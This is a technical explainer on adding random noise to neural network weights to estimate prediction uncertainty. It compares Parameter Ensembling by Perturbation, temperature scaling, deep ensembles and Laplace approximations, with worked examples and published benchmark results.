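# Adding random noise to neural network weights to estimate reliability, and its side effects

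## Weight noise and the error it is meant to estimate

A neural network is a function with a very large number of adjustable constants, called weights. An input, such as the pixel values of a photograph, passes through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the products and applies a simple non-linear function to each sum, often a rectified linear unit (ReLU), which turns negative numbers into zero. Training starts with random weights and gradually adjusts them until the outputs match the known answers for a set of examples.

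Weight noise is a way to estimate a neural network's error after training. The user adds small random numbers to the weights of the trained network (the base network), runs the altered copy on an input, and repeats this with new random numbers. The user treats the answer as reliable if it barely changes from copy to copy, and as doubtful if it varies widely. The method is attractive because it needs no retraining and works on a network that somebody else built. It is less clear whether the variation is closely related to the real chance of error.

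### Why a softmax probability is not an error bar

Ordinary training produces a point estimate, which *Hands-on Bayesian Neural Networks*, by Jospin, Laga and colleagues, describes as a single value for each weight, with all other possible settings discarded. Some of those settings would have fitted the training examples about equally well but given different answers on new inputs. The trained network contains no record of them and gives only one output per input.

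When the output is a house price, the lack of an error bar is plain to see. A classifier hides it better, because its last step, the softmax, turns the raw scores z (the logits) into positive numbers that add up to 1:

probability of class k = exp(zₖ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K))

Softmax converts logits of 2, 1 and 0 into 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The largest is the network's confidence, which may differ from the chance that the answer is right.

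A neural network's confidence often doesn't match its accuracy. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) tested a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, and found that its average confidence was well above its accuracy. They explain that once a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can still lower the training loss by pushing the probabilities closer to 1. In one training run, the error on test images fell from 29% to 27% while the quality of the probabilities got worse. The degree of overconfidence varies between networks. In *Torch-Uncertainty*, Lafage, Laurent and colleagues (2025) applied a standard correction for overconfidence to a vision transformer, a more recent kind of image classifier, and its calibration figures stayed the same to two decimal places.

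The problem is worse for inputs unlike anything in the training data. Gal and Ghahramani (2016), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, sketch a two-class problem in which a single fitted curve, extended far beyond the data, assigns a distant point to class 1 with probability 1, although many other curves through the same data would disagree there. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, show that ReLU networks normally behave this way. Far enough out in any one direction, such a network is a straight-line function, so the gaps between its logits generally grow with distance, whether or not any training example lay in that direction. The softmax then turns a large gap into a probability near 1.

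A low probability can mislead as well. *A Structured Review of Literature on Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2024) gives the example of ten separately trained networks that all assign 0.3 to the same class. A 0.3 from one network looks like ignorance, but when all ten agree, it looks more like a settled finding that the case is ambiguous.

### Two kinds of doubt, and how to score them

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the data, and more data would not remove it. For example, nobody can predict the next toss of a fair coin, however many tosses they have seen. Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty that more training data could remove. *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Kang, Bakman and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model trained mostly on English and then applied to a language with few written sources. Weight noise is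 meant to estimate epistemic uncertainty. The ten networks that agree on 0.3 show aleatoric uncertainty and hardly any epistemic uncertainty.

Epistemic doubt should be larger for inputs unlike the training data (out-of-distribution) than for inputs like it (in-distribution). For a classifier of cats and dogs, a new snapshot of a dog is in-distribution and a chest X-ray is out-of-distribution.

Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) point out in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* that uncertainty estimates are hard to check because there is usually no true value to compare them with. For example, nobody can look up how uncertain a network should have been about a particular photograph. Researchers therefore use indirect scores computed over many inputs.

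Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies: of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8, about 80 should be right. The expected calibration error (ECE) puts a number on the shortfall. It sorts n predictions into bins B by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighted by the size of the bin:

ECE = Σ (|B| / n) · |accuracy(B) − confidence(B)|

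Suppose half the predictions have 90% confidence and are right 80% of the time, and the other half have 60% confidence and are right 60% of the time. The ECE is then 5%. For the 110-layer network above, Guo and colleagues measured 16.53%.

A network can have a good ECE without making useful predictions. For example, a forecaster who gives the yearly average chance of rain every morning is well calibrated but does not distinguish rainy days from dry ones. It is harder to get a good negative log-likelihood (NLL) this way. The NLL is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the true answer, summed or averaged over the examples. An example contributes 0.11 if that probability is 0.9, and 4.6 if it is 0.01. The expected NLL is lowest only when the stated probabilities equal the true ones. Because the NLL depends on both accuracy and calibration, an improvement in NLL alone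 does not show which of them got better.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures only how well a score ranks cases. It is the probability that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one, and 0.5 is chance level. If a doubt score has an AUROC of 0.9 for separating X-rays from dogs, it gives the X-ray the higher doubt in nine out of ten pairs of one X-ray and one dog. Doubling every score would not change the AUROC, so a method can have a high AUROC even if its error bars are much too large or too small.

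The plain softmax does fairly well by this measure, despite its faults. *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (2021) reports an AUROC of 84% for softmax confidence in one test of out-of-distribution detection. In the benchmark of Lafage and colleagues, a score taken from the single output of a vision transformer reached 90.75% on inputs far from the training data and 77.96% on nearer ones. Weight noise has to outperform these scores, which the network already provides without extra computation.

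### The recipe

1. Draw the noise. For each copy i, draw a random number εᵢ for every weight from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and set wᵢ = w₀ + σεᵢ. Here w₀ stands for the weights of the base network and σ is the noise scale. Some versions multiply the weights by random factors instead.
2. Run the perturbed copies. Feed the same input x to each of the M copies and record the probabilities p(y | x, wᵢ).
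3. Average them. The ensemble average is p̄(y | x) = (1/M) Σ p(y | x, wᵢ).
4. Measure the spread. The simplest choice is the standard deviation of the copies' probabilities for one class, √(Σ (pᵢ − p̄)² / (M − 1)).

A base network might give two images the same confidence, 0.92. Five perturbed copies give the first image 0.92, 0.90, 0.94, 0.91 and 0.93, which average 0.92 with a spread of 0.016. They give the second 0.99, 0.60, 0.95, 0.35 and 0.81, which average 0.74 with a spread of 0.27. The noise has separated two cases with the same softmax confidence, but it has also changed the prediction for the second, which the user may not want.

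This method takes M runs instead of one, though the added time can be slight on a small network. Yuan, Li and Kuruoglu (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification With Noise Injection in Neural Networks*, timed an eight-layer image classifier at 1.10 seconds for one noisy pass over a test set, 1.26 seconds for ten and 4.92 seconds for a hundred. Extra passes would add relatively more time on a large model that already uses the hardware's full capacity.

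Climate modellers had developed much the same procedure by the early 2000s, called perturbed-parameter ensembles. A climate model contains constants that nobody can measure exactly, such as the rate at which surrounding air mixes into a rising cloud. The modellers ran one model many times with different plausible values and used the range of simulated warming as a measure of uncertainty. An expert can name a sensible range for each of these constants because it has a physical meaning, but nobody can do that for a single weight among the millions in a neural network.

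### Averaging over weights that fit the data

Bayesian statistics offers a principled way to set the range. It begins with a prior p(w), which says how plausible each setting of the weights is before any data, and multiplies it by how well that setting accounts for the training data D. The result, after rescaling, is the posterior p(w | D). The prediction for a new input is then an average over all settings, each weighted by its posterior probability:

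p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | D) dw

In *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks*, Blundell, Cornebise and colleagues (2015) liken averaging predictions over the posterior to using an ensemble of infinitely many networks, and note that nobody can compute this average exactly for a network of practical size. Instead, one can draw a limited number of weight settings from an approximation to the posterior and average their predictions, which is the third step of the recipe. Under this reading, the spread of the predictions measures epistemic uncertainty, because more data would change little where the networks that fit the data agree.

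The formula requires weights drawn from the posterior, but the recipe adds random noise to w₀. The noisy weights can substitute for posterior samples only if several conditions hold.

The perturbed copies must still fit the training data about as well as the base network does. If the noise scale σ is too large, the copies disagree because the noise has damaged them. If σ is too small, the copies are nearly identical and their predictions show almost no spread on any input, even one unlike the training data.

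The shape of the noise distribution matters too. Consider a network with only two weights and the output w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and suppose that x₂ was zero in every training example. The data then determine w₁ closely but contain no information about w₂, so the posterior is narrow in one direction and wide in the other. Networks drawn from it give similar outputs for the input (1, 0) and widely varying outputs for (0, 1), as they should. Adding noise with standard deviation σ to both weights instead produces a spread of exactly σ on both inputs. This spread measures how sensitive the output is to the weights, which in this case has nothing to do with lack of data. Equal noise may do better in real networks, which are far more complex, and the method called Parameter Ensembling by Perturbation assumes that it does. But the example lends some support to a remark by Lakshminarayanan and colleagues about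 dropout (a technique that switches off random parts of a network), that any sensible approximation to the posterior has to depend on the training data. The Laplace approximation does so by setting the width of the noise from the curvature of the training loss.

Lastly, the neighbourhood of w₀ must contain most of the disagreement among networks that fit the training data. This is probably the hardest condition to meet. A large network has many solutions that fit the training data but make different predictions on other inputs. These solutions are far apart in weight space, so small noise around one of them cannot reach the others, however carefully it is shaped. Weight noise will therefore underestimate uncertainty on inputs where those solutions disagree but the neighbours of w₀ do not.

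Deep ensembles, an alternative proposed by Lakshminarayanan and colleagues, reach several solutions by training a handful of networks (five by default) from different random starting weights and averaging their probabilities. In the benchmark of Lafage and colleagues, an ensemble of three vision transformers lowered the NLL from 0.71 to 0.65 but took three times as much computation to train. Temperature scaling, another alternative, needs much less computation. It divides all the logits by a single number T, fitted on held-out data, which softens or sharpens the probabilities without changing which class ranks first. Temperature scaling reduced the ECE of Guo and colleagues' 110-layer network from 16.53% to 1.26%.

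### Noise during training and noise after it

Other methods add noise from the start of training. In Bayes by Backprop, developed by Blundell and colleagues, each weight has its own mean and standard deviation. Each training step draws a random value for every weight, computes the loss with those values, and adjusts the means and standard deviations. One term in the loss measures the fit to the data, and another penalises departure from the prior. The method has to learn twice as many parameters as an ordinary network, but the data help determine how much noise each weight gets.

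Monte Carlo Noise Injection, the method of Yuan and colleagues, is closer to the recipe above. It adds Gaussian noise to the weights during both training and prediction, at a level that is either fixed or learned. The mean of many noisy passes is the prediction, and their variance is the estimate of uncertainty. Yuan and colleagues also argue that this training amounts to approximate Bayesian inference in a related statistical model, a deep Gaussian process. Their argument depends on the training loss under noise, so it doesn't support adding noise only after training.

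A network trained in this way ought to tolerate noise better, and a short calculation gives the reason. For small independent noise of scale σ on every weight, the average training loss is approximately

L(w) + (σ²/2) · (sum of the second derivatives of L with respect to each weight)

Training under noise therefore lowers both the loss and its curvature. It favours flat regions, where small changes to the weights raise the loss only slightly, over sharp minima, where the same changes raise it a lot. Ordinary training may also end in a flat region, but its loss function has no term that directly penalises curvature.

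The measured benefits are modest so far. On CIFAR-10, a ten-class set of small photographs, Yuan and colleagues' learned-noise network had an ECE of 0.0143, compared with 0.0198 for an ordinary network. These values varied by 0.003 to 0.005 between runs. Accuracy fell from 72.05% to 71.19% with the learned noise. The ordinary network ran without noise, so the figures do not show how much worse it would have done with the same noise.

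Yuan and colleagues note that adding noise only at prediction time works with networks that are already trained. They also note that the results depend heavily on the starting network and that users must find the right noise level by trial and error.

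## Adding the same amount of noise to every weight

The simplest version of the method uses one noise scale for all the weights and chooses it by testing different values on labelled data. Mehrtash, Abolmaesumi and colleagues developed this version in *PEP* (Parameter Ensembling by Perturbation, 2020). They wanted better probabilities from networks that were already trained, for use when retraining would cost too much or the training data are private, as medical records often are.

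### The algorithm

PEP also searches for a value of σ. This requires a validation set, which is a set of labelled examples not used in training.

1. Pick a trial value of σ and form M perturbed copies, w₀ + σεⱼ.
2. Compute the log-likelihood of the ensemble average on the validation set, ℓ(σ) = Σᵢ ln [(1/M) Σⱼ p(yᵢ | xᵢ, w₀ + σεⱼ)].
3. Try other values of σ and keep the one with the highest ℓ(σ).
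4. For new inputs, use the ensemble average at that σ as the prediction.

The log-likelihood is the NLL with its sign reversed, so step 3 selects the noise level with the lowest validation NLL. Setting σ to zero leaves the base network unchanged.

Mehrtash and colleagues looked for the best σ with golden-section search, a method for curves that rise to a single peak and then fall. It compares the curve at two points inside a range and discards the end of the range beyond the lower point. Each round leaves about 62% of the range. The next round can reuse one of the two points, so it needs only one new trial. They searched between 0.00005 and 0.005 for seven rounds, enough to locate the peak to within about 0.0002. Each trial used 5 copies and the final predictions used 10. In their tests on large image classifiers, they added noise to the weights of all the convolutional layers, which slide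 small filters across the image.

Mehrtash and colleagues were somewhat surprised to find a clear peak at a σ above zero, since the best σ would be zero if noise only did harm. For a network called InceptionV3, the log-likelihood of the ensemble average rose until σ reached about 0.00185 and then dropped steeply. With a little noise, several of the single copies also did slightly better than the base network, but their improvement ended at a smaller σ than the average's did.

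### Why a little noise can raise the likelihood

A short calculation shows when the peak should appear. Take one validation example, and let p(w) be the probability that a network with weights w gives to the true answer. For small σ, a Taylor expansion gives the probability in a perturbed copy:

p(w₀ + σε) ≈ p + σ Σₖ εₖ ∂ₖp + (σ²/2) Σₖ Σₘ εₖεₘ ∂ₖ∂ₘp

Here ∂ₖ is the derivative with respect to weight k, and all derivatives are taken at w₀. Now average over the noise. The terms in εₖ alone vanish, because positive and negative values cancel. Products of two different noise values also average to zero, while each εₖ² averages to 1. Only the second derivative for each weight on its own remains, and the sum of these is the Laplacian, Δp:

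average of p ≈ p + (σ²/2) Δp

The logarithm of the average is therefore higher than ln p by about (σ²/2) Δp/p. Differentiating ln p twice gives Δp/p = Δ ln p + |∇ ln p|², where |∇ ln p|² is the sum of the squared first derivatives. Adding up over all validation examples gives the formula of Mehrtash and colleagues:

gain ≈ (σ²/2) · [Δℓ + Σᵢ |∇ ln pᵢ|²]

Δℓ is the Laplacian of the base network's log-likelihood. The sum of squared gradients is the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of the empirical Fisher information matrix.

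The Laplacian term, (σ²/2) Δℓ, is the average change in a single copy's log-likelihood. It is normally negative, because the log-likelihood falls in every direction from a peak. The Fisher term is the gain from averaging the copies' probabilities before taking the logarithm, and it is never negative. For example, if one copy gives the true answer a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.1, their average log-probability is −1.20, but averaging the probabilities first gives −0.69.

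If w₀ is close to the peak of the validation log-likelihood, the two terms should roughly cancel, because they then estimate the same quantity with opposite signs. In an overfitted network, training has moved the weights to the peak for the training data, which is some way from the peak for new data. The gradients on the validation examples are then larger, and the Laplacian may even be positive. Mehrtash and colleagues offer this account as a conjecture.

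A two-class example shows why the terms cancel. Suppose the difference between the two logits is a linear function of the weights. For inputs of equal size, each example contributes to the gain in proportion to (1 − p)(1 − 2p), where p is the probability the network gives to the correct class. If the network is 99% confident and wrong, p is 0.01 and the contribution is 0.97. If it is 99% confident and right, the contribution is −0.0098. One confident mistake therefore balances 99 confident successes. A calibrated network makes one mistake per 99 successes at this confidence, so it gains nothing from a little noise. An overconfident network makes more mistakes than that, so it gains.

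The measurements fit this account. Mehrtash and colleagues saved small image classifiers after every pass through the training data and measured overfitting as the test NLL minus the training NLL. The more overfitted a network was, the more PEP improved it and the larger the best σ became. This makes σ harder to interpret, because it depends on how overconfident the network has become and does not simply measure how weakly the data constrain the weights.

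The calculation also explains why σ has to be chosen on held-out data. The network is already near its peak performance on the training examples, so a search for σ there would find little or no benefit from adding noise. But the calculation holds only for small σ and doesn't estimate where performance peaks.

### Results on image classifiers

Mehrtash and colleagues tested PEP on six networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They took 50,000 images from the ImageNet validation set, used 5,000 to choose σ, and tested on the other 45,000. For comparison, they fitted a temperature T on the same 5,000 images.

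| Network | Best σ | NLL: base / temperature / PEP | ECE (%): base / temperature / PEP | Error (%): base / PEP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet121 | 0.0019 | 1.030 / 1.018 / 0.997 | 3.47 / 1.52 / 2.03 | 25.73 / 25.13 |
| DenseNet169 | 0.0029 | 1.035 / 1.007 / 0.940 | 5.47 / 1.75 / 2.35 | 25.31 / 23.74 |
| InceptionV3 | 0.0019 | 0.994 / 0.975 / 0.950 | 1.80 / 4.19 / 2.46 | 22.96 / 22.26 |
| ResNet50 | 0.0026 | 1.084 / 1.057 / 1.023 | 5.08 / 1.97 / 2.94 | 26.09 / 25.18 |
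| VGG16 | 0.0018 | 1.199 / 1.193 / 1.164 | 2.52 / 2.08 / 1.64 | 29.39 / 28.83 |
| VGG19 | 0.0010 | 1.176 / 1.171 / 1.165 | 4.77 / 4.50 / 4.48 | 28.99 / 28.75 |

DenseNet169 improved the most. Its NLL fell from 1.035 to 0.940, its ECE from 5.47% to 2.35%, and its error from 25.31% to 23.74%, or about 700 more images classified correctly. PEP had the lowest NLL for every network, and the advantage was statistically significant for all but VGG19.

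The ECE results are more mixed. Temperature scaling did better than PEP on three of the six networks. InceptionV3 was already well calibrated, and PEP raised its ECE from 1.80% to 2.46% even though its NLL improved. Part of PEP's advantage in NLL probably comes from its lower error, since temperature scaling cannot change which class ranks first.

These results are for convolutional networks from 2020 or earlier and may not carry over to newer designs such as vision transformers. Some more recent methods also correct for the noise, such as *Perturb and Correct* (2026), which refits the layer after the perturbed one.

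In the smaller experiments, Mehrtash and colleagues trained small networks from scratch on handwritten digits, pictures of clothing, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, 25 times each. Temperature scaling had a lower average NLL and ECE than PEP in all five experiments, though some of the differences were within the variation between runs. On CIFAR-10, PEP lowered the ECE from 11.7% to 4.6%, while temperature scaling lowered it to 1.3%. On CIFAR-100, PEP lowered it from 9.8% to 5.5% and temperature scaling to 2.0%. PEP also lost its advantage in accuracy in these experiments, because it barely changed the error rates.

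Deep ensembles had much lower NLLs than either method. An ensemble of ten networks reached 0.709 on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.982 for PEP, 0.956 for temperature scaling and 1.063 for the base network. On CIFAR-100 it reached 2.159, compared with 2.651 for PEP. Most of this advantage probably came from more accurate predictions, since the ensemble cut the CIFAR-10 error from 33% to 23%. Its ECE on CIFAR-10 was 8.9%, worse than PEP's.

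Mehrtash and colleagues also ran one test with unfamiliar inputs. They trained a larger network on five of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, ran it on all ten, and measured how far apart its outputs were for the familiar and unfamiliar classes. Averaging over random copies with PEP raised this distance, a symmetrised Kullback–Leibler divergence, from 0.47 to 0.72. Temperature scaling, which only divides the logits by a single number, raised it almost as much, to 0.71.

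### Why the noise acts like a temperature

With two classes, the probability p depends only on the margin a, the difference between the two logits, through p = 1/(1 + exp(−a)). A margin of 2 gives a probability of 0.88. If random noise with standard deviation 2 is added to the margin, a draw of +2 raises the probability to 0.98 and a draw of −2 lowers it to 0.50. The average of these two is 0.74, which is below 0.88 because a probability near 1 can fall further than it can rise.

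Mucsányi, Da Costa and Hennig (2025), in *Rethinking Approximate Gaussian Inference in Classification*, give an approximate formula for the average over the whole bell curve. If s is the standard deviation of the noise on the margin, then

average p ≈ 1/(1 + exp(−a/T)), with T = √(1 + πs²/8)

For s = 2, T is 1.60, so the margin shrinks from 2 to 1.25 and the probability falls to about 0.78 (exact integration gives 0.77). The formula comes from replacing the S-shaped curve with the cumulative bell curve, which is similar. *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) explains that averaging the cumulative bell curve over Gaussian noise gives the same curve with a smaller argument, and that the reduction grows with the variance.

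Dividing the margin by 1.60 is the same as temperature scaling with T = 1.60. If weight noise produced the same s on every input, averaging over many copies would give the same result as a single division but take much more computation. Averaging can do more only if s varies between inputs. Suppose two inputs both have a margin of 2, but s is 2 for the first and 0.5 for the second. Their average probabilities are then 0.78 and 0.87, whereas temperature scaling would give them equal probabilities. It is a separate question whether the prediction with more noise is less reliable. If the noise is confined to the last layer, s depends only on the size of the signal entering that layer. Noise in earlier layers can also shift the average margin, which this formula leaves out.

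How closely the noise resembles a temperature also depends on how the copies' outputs are combined. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) examines a case where Gaussian noise of scale σ is added to each logit of a language model and the model picks the token (a piece of text) with the highest noisy score. For two tokens with nearly equal logits, this is close to sampling at a temperature of about 0.83σ. For larger gaps, the two methods differ. With σ = 1 and a gap of 4, the noise picks the weaker token about 0.2% of the time, while sampling at temperature 0.83 picks it about 0.8% of the time.

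### Is it a Laplace approximation?

When PEP was reviewed for NeurIPS 2020, which published it, one reviewer objected that the idea was not very new because Ritter and colleagues had already used a Laplace approximation for neural networks in 2018, putting a Gaussian around the trained weights and sampling from it. Another reviewer complained that PEP performed much worse than two competing methods, and a third doubted that it reliably improved ECE or classification error.

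Mehrtash and colleagues accepted much of this in their published NeurIPS reply. They described PEP as perhaps the simplest possible Laplace approximation, since it uses one variance for all the weights and sets it using validation data instead of curvature. They expected a more detailed Gaussian to perform better, but argued that computing it takes extra work and is impractical for networks that are already trained. They agreed that deep ensembles and dropout did better, but said that deep ensembles need more training and dropout requires changes to the network. They also said that PEP improved ECE in eight of nine experiments. Three reviewers supported acceptance, and NeurIPS asked in its decision for a clearer account of the link to earlier Bayesian work.

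The practical reply is a good reason to use PEP, but it doesn't show what PEP estimates. PEP picks the σ that gives the best average predictions on the validation set, so the spread of its copies might still be too small or too large on any particular input. The experiments with PEP tested the average predictions but didn't test the spread.

### The largest noise that does little harm

A later method for language models chooses a single noise scale by a different rule. Developers often adapt a language model to a task with a low-rank adapter (LoRA), which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small correction to them, the product of two thin matrices. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Training-Free Bayesianization for Low-Rank Adapters of Large Language Models*, add noise to a finished adapter. They use a binary search of at most five rounds on 500 training examples to look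 for the largest σ that keeps the change in NLL within a tolerance, 0.3% by default. Unlike PEP's rule, this one can work on training data, because it doesn't require the noise to improve the NLL.

Shi and colleagues prove that their search is equivalent to a generalised form of Bayesian inference, provided that the NLL curves upwards as σ grows and the prior is wide enough. They prove that a matching tolerance exists for each strength of the prior's influence, but not that 0.3% is the right one, so the user still chooses how much uncertainty to report.

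On Llama 3.1 8B, an open language model, their method lowered the ECE of an ordinary adapter from 9.77% to 7.20% on a set of science questions, and its NLL from 0.61 to 0.46. They also compared equal noise on every entry of the weight correction with noise confined to the directions that the adapter uses. In one test, on a different adapter with an ECE of 15.43%, equal noise lowered the ECE to 10.42% and confined noise lowered it to 8.16%. On college chemistry questions, which were far from the training data, equal noise gave an ECE of 17.78% and confined noise gave 18.45%, a difference within the variation between runs. Equal noise was a reasonable choice here, though confining it often helped on familiar data.

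Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Adaptation Gym*, compared several Bayesian adapter methods, including that of Shi and colleagues, on Qwen3 language models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, and found that temperature scaling was often competitive on the usual tests. One reason is that fine-tuning improves scores on these tests very little. On one test, a model scored 91.2% before fine-tuning and 91.8% after, so the Bayesian methods were mostly a compute-heavy way to recalibrate a model on familiar questions. Such tests are poorly suited to showing whether weight noise detects gaps in a model's knowledge.

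### Using the spread to set cases aside

Ferrante, Boccato and Toschi (2024), in *Enabling uncertainty estimation in neural networks through weight perturbation*, used the spread itself to decide which brain scans a doctor should check. They converted each of 376 scans, half from people with Alzheimer's disease and half from healthy people, into a map of how local brain volume differed from a standard template. They trained a convolutional network on 80% of the maps and kept the rest for testing.

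After training, they added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to the weights of the last layer only. They chose this value empirically rather than searching for it as PEP does. They ran each test scan 100 times and computed the standard deviation of the leading class's probability. If it exceeded a threshold, the network gave no diagnosis and the scan went to human review.

| Largest spread accepted | Share of scans kept | Accuracy on scans kept |
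|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 75.0% | 94.7% |
| 0.005 | 78.9% | 91.6% |
| 0.01 | 82.9% | 90.4% |
| 0.05 | 96.0% | 87.6% |
| 0.10 | 100% | 86.8% |

The base network had an accuracy of 86% on a test set of 76 scans, and the noisy network got 10 of them wrong. The strictest threshold set aside 19 scans, including 7 of the 10 mistakes, and accuracy on the remaining three-quarters rose to 95%. The spread therefore carried some information about which answers were wrong.

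But the evidence is limited. The 95% accuracy comes from 54 correct out of 57, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 85% to 99%. Ferrante and colleagues also tried the thresholds on the same test scans they used to report the accuracy, so the best threshold may look better than it would on new patients.

They also did not compare the spread with the plain softmax confidence, which needs no noise. For a small amount of noise on the last layer of a two-class network, the spread is approximately

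p(1 − p) · √2 · s · |h|

where s is the noise scale and |h| is the size of the signal entering the last layer. The factor p(1 − p) depends only on the original confidence. It is 0.24 at a confidence of 0.6 and 0.0099 at 0.99, a 24-fold difference. Unless |h| varies a great deal between scans, ranking the scans by spread would give nearly the same order as ranking them by confidence. Ferrante and colleagues interpret a large spread as a sign that a scan differs from the training data, but a scan can also have a large spread just because it lies near the boundary between the two diagnoses.

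## Fitting the noise to the loss surface, the training path or dropout

A network's training loss is much more sensitive to some weight changes than to others. Near a minimum, a step of size δ in a direction where the loss has curvature λ raises the loss by about λδ²/2. If a network has two weights, with curvature 100 for w₁ and 1 for w₂, noise with standard deviation 0.1 on both raises the loss by 0.5 on average through w₁ and by 0.005 through w₂. At this noise level, w₂ stays well inside the range of values that fit the training data.

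The contrast is greater in real networks. *A Simple Baseline for Bayesian Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (Maddox, Garipov and colleagues, 2019) reports the curvature of the training loss for a 164-layer image classifier at the end of training as 3,580 in the steepest direction and −272 in another, where the loss bent downwards. Noise of equal size in every direction has to be small enough for the steepest ones, so it explores very little of the rest. Other methods give each direction its own amount of noise.

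### The Laplace approximation

The training loss L is usually the NLL of the training examples plus weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Weight decay of (α/2) times the sum of the squared weights corresponds to a Gaussian prior with variance 1/α, so α is the prior precision. With this penalty, L is the negative log posterior, up to a constant.

The Laplace approximation replaces L with a parabola. Daxberger, Kristiadi and colleagues (2021), in *Laplace Redux*, trace the idea to Laplace's work in 1774 and its use in neural networks to David MacKay in 1992. A second-order expansion around the trained weights gives

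L(w) ≈ L(w₀) + ½ (w − w₀)ᵀ H (w − w₀)

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of L. The first-order term is missing because the slope is zero at a minimum. The posterior, which is proportional to exp(−L), then becomes a Gaussian centred on w₀ with covariance

Σ = H⁻¹ = (curvature of the NLL + αI)⁻¹

where I is the identity matrix. The user computes this covariance once, draws copies as w = w₀ + Σ^½ε, and averages their predictions as before.

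Suppose the two weights belong to the linear network from the first section, with output w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Its training set now has 100 examples with the input (1, 0) and one with the input (0, 1), all with measurement noise of variance 1. This gives the curvatures of 100 and 1. With a prior precision of 1, the standard deviations are

- for w₁: 1/√(100 + 1) ≈ 0.10
- for w₂: 1/√(1 + 1) ≈ 0.71

The output therefore has a spread of 0.10 on the familiar input (1, 0) and 0.71 on the rare input (0, 1). Noise of equal size on every weight would give a spread of about 0.12 on both inputs if it raised the training NLL by the same average amount.

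The approximation is exact for this linear network. In a deep network, the parabola matches the loss only near w₀, and wide noise in a flat direction can easily move the weights outside that region.

The prior precision α matters most where the data contain the least information. Raising it from 1 to 10 in the example changes the standard deviations to 0.095 and 0.30. In a direction with no curvature, the standard deviation is 1/√α, which depends only on the prior. Large networks have many nearly flat directions, so α largely determines how much noise they get.

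Daxberger and colleagues describe several ways to choose it. One is to maximise the likelihood of held-out data, as PEP does for σ. Earlier work found that this left networks overconfident on outliers, and added a term that rewards low confidence on a set of out-of-distribution inputs. Another way needs only the training data. It maximises the marginal likelihood, which is the probability of the training data averaged over the prior. Under the Laplace approximation, a direction with curvature λ and trained weight w₀ contributes

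½ ln(α/(λ + α)) − αw₀²/2

to the logarithm of the marginal likelihood. The first term penalises a prior much wider than the data support, and the second penalises a prior too narrow for the trained weight.

### Making the curvature matrix manageable

The formula fails where the curvature is negative, because a variance cannot be negative. The usual remedy is the generalised Gauss-Newton matrix (GGN), which splits the calculation into a step from weights to logits and a step from logits to loss:

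G = Σₙ JₙᵀΛₙJₙ

For training example n, Jₙ contains the derivatives of the logits with respect to the weights, and Λₙ contains the second derivatives of the loss with respect to the logits. The GGN omits the Hessian's other term, which involves the second derivatives of the logits. The usual losses are convex in the logits, so G never has negative curvature. For these losses, G equals the Fisher information matrix.

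With two classes, Λₙ reduces to p(1 − p), which is close to zero for training examples that the network classifies with near certainty. These examples therefore do little to narrow the noise, so an overconfident network gets wider noise, other things being equal.

The other obstacle is the size of the curvature matrix, which has D² entries for a network with D weights. For ResNet-50, an image classifier with about 25 million weights, that is about 625 trillion numbers, or 2.5 petabytes at four bytes each. Inverting the matrix takes on the order of D³ operations.

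The simplest shortcut keeps only the diagonal, which holds each weight's own curvature, so it ignores how weights can compensate for one another. Suppose x₁ and x₂ both equal 1 in all 100 training examples. The data determine the sum w₁ + w₂ closely, but not the difference. The full Laplace covariance gives a spread of 0.10 on the familiar input (1, 1) and 1.41 on the unfamiliar input (1, −1). The diagonal version gives 0.14 on both, which is a tenth of the correct spread on the unfamiliar input. In the experiments of Daxberger and colleagues, diagonal versions did significantly worse than the next shortcut.

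Kronecker-factored approximate curvature (KFAC) treats the layers as independent but keeps the relations between weights within each layer. The gradient for a single weight is the signal a entering it multiplied by the gradient g at the unit it feeds. KFAC assumes that these two factors are independent and approximates a layer's curvature by

F ≈ E[aaᵀ] ⊗ E[ggᵀ]

The Kronecker product, written ⊗, multiplies every entry of one matrix by the whole of the other. The user only has to store and invert the two small matrices. A common version adds √α to the diagonal of each to account for the prior. This also adds unwanted cross terms, which make the noise somewhat too narrow.

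| Curvature kept for one layer | Numbers stored | Layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Full | (inputs × outputs)² | 1 trillion (4 TB) |
| KFAC | inputs² + outputs² | 2 million (8 MB) |
| Diagonal | inputs × outputs | 1 million (4 MB) |

A third shortcut adds noise only to the last layer. With 512 inputs and ten classes, that layer has 5,120 weights, and their full covariance takes only about 105 MB. With 2,048 inputs and 1,000 classes, it has two million weights, and the covariance still has to be approximated with KFAC. The logits are linear in the last-layer weights, so Gaussian noise on these weights produces Gaussian noise on the logits. The temperature-like formula from the previous section, or its extension to many classes, then gives the approximate average probability without sampling.

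Daxberger and colleagues compared many combinations of these choices on small image datasets and made last-layer KFAC the default in their software package. Applying Laplace to all the weights of a finished network typically gave worse results because the sampled networks fitted the data poorly. Predicting with a linearised network can reduce this problem. However, Franchi, Laurent and colleagues point out in *Make Me a BNN* that the last-layer version uses only high-level features, even though signs that an input is unusual often appear in earlier layers.

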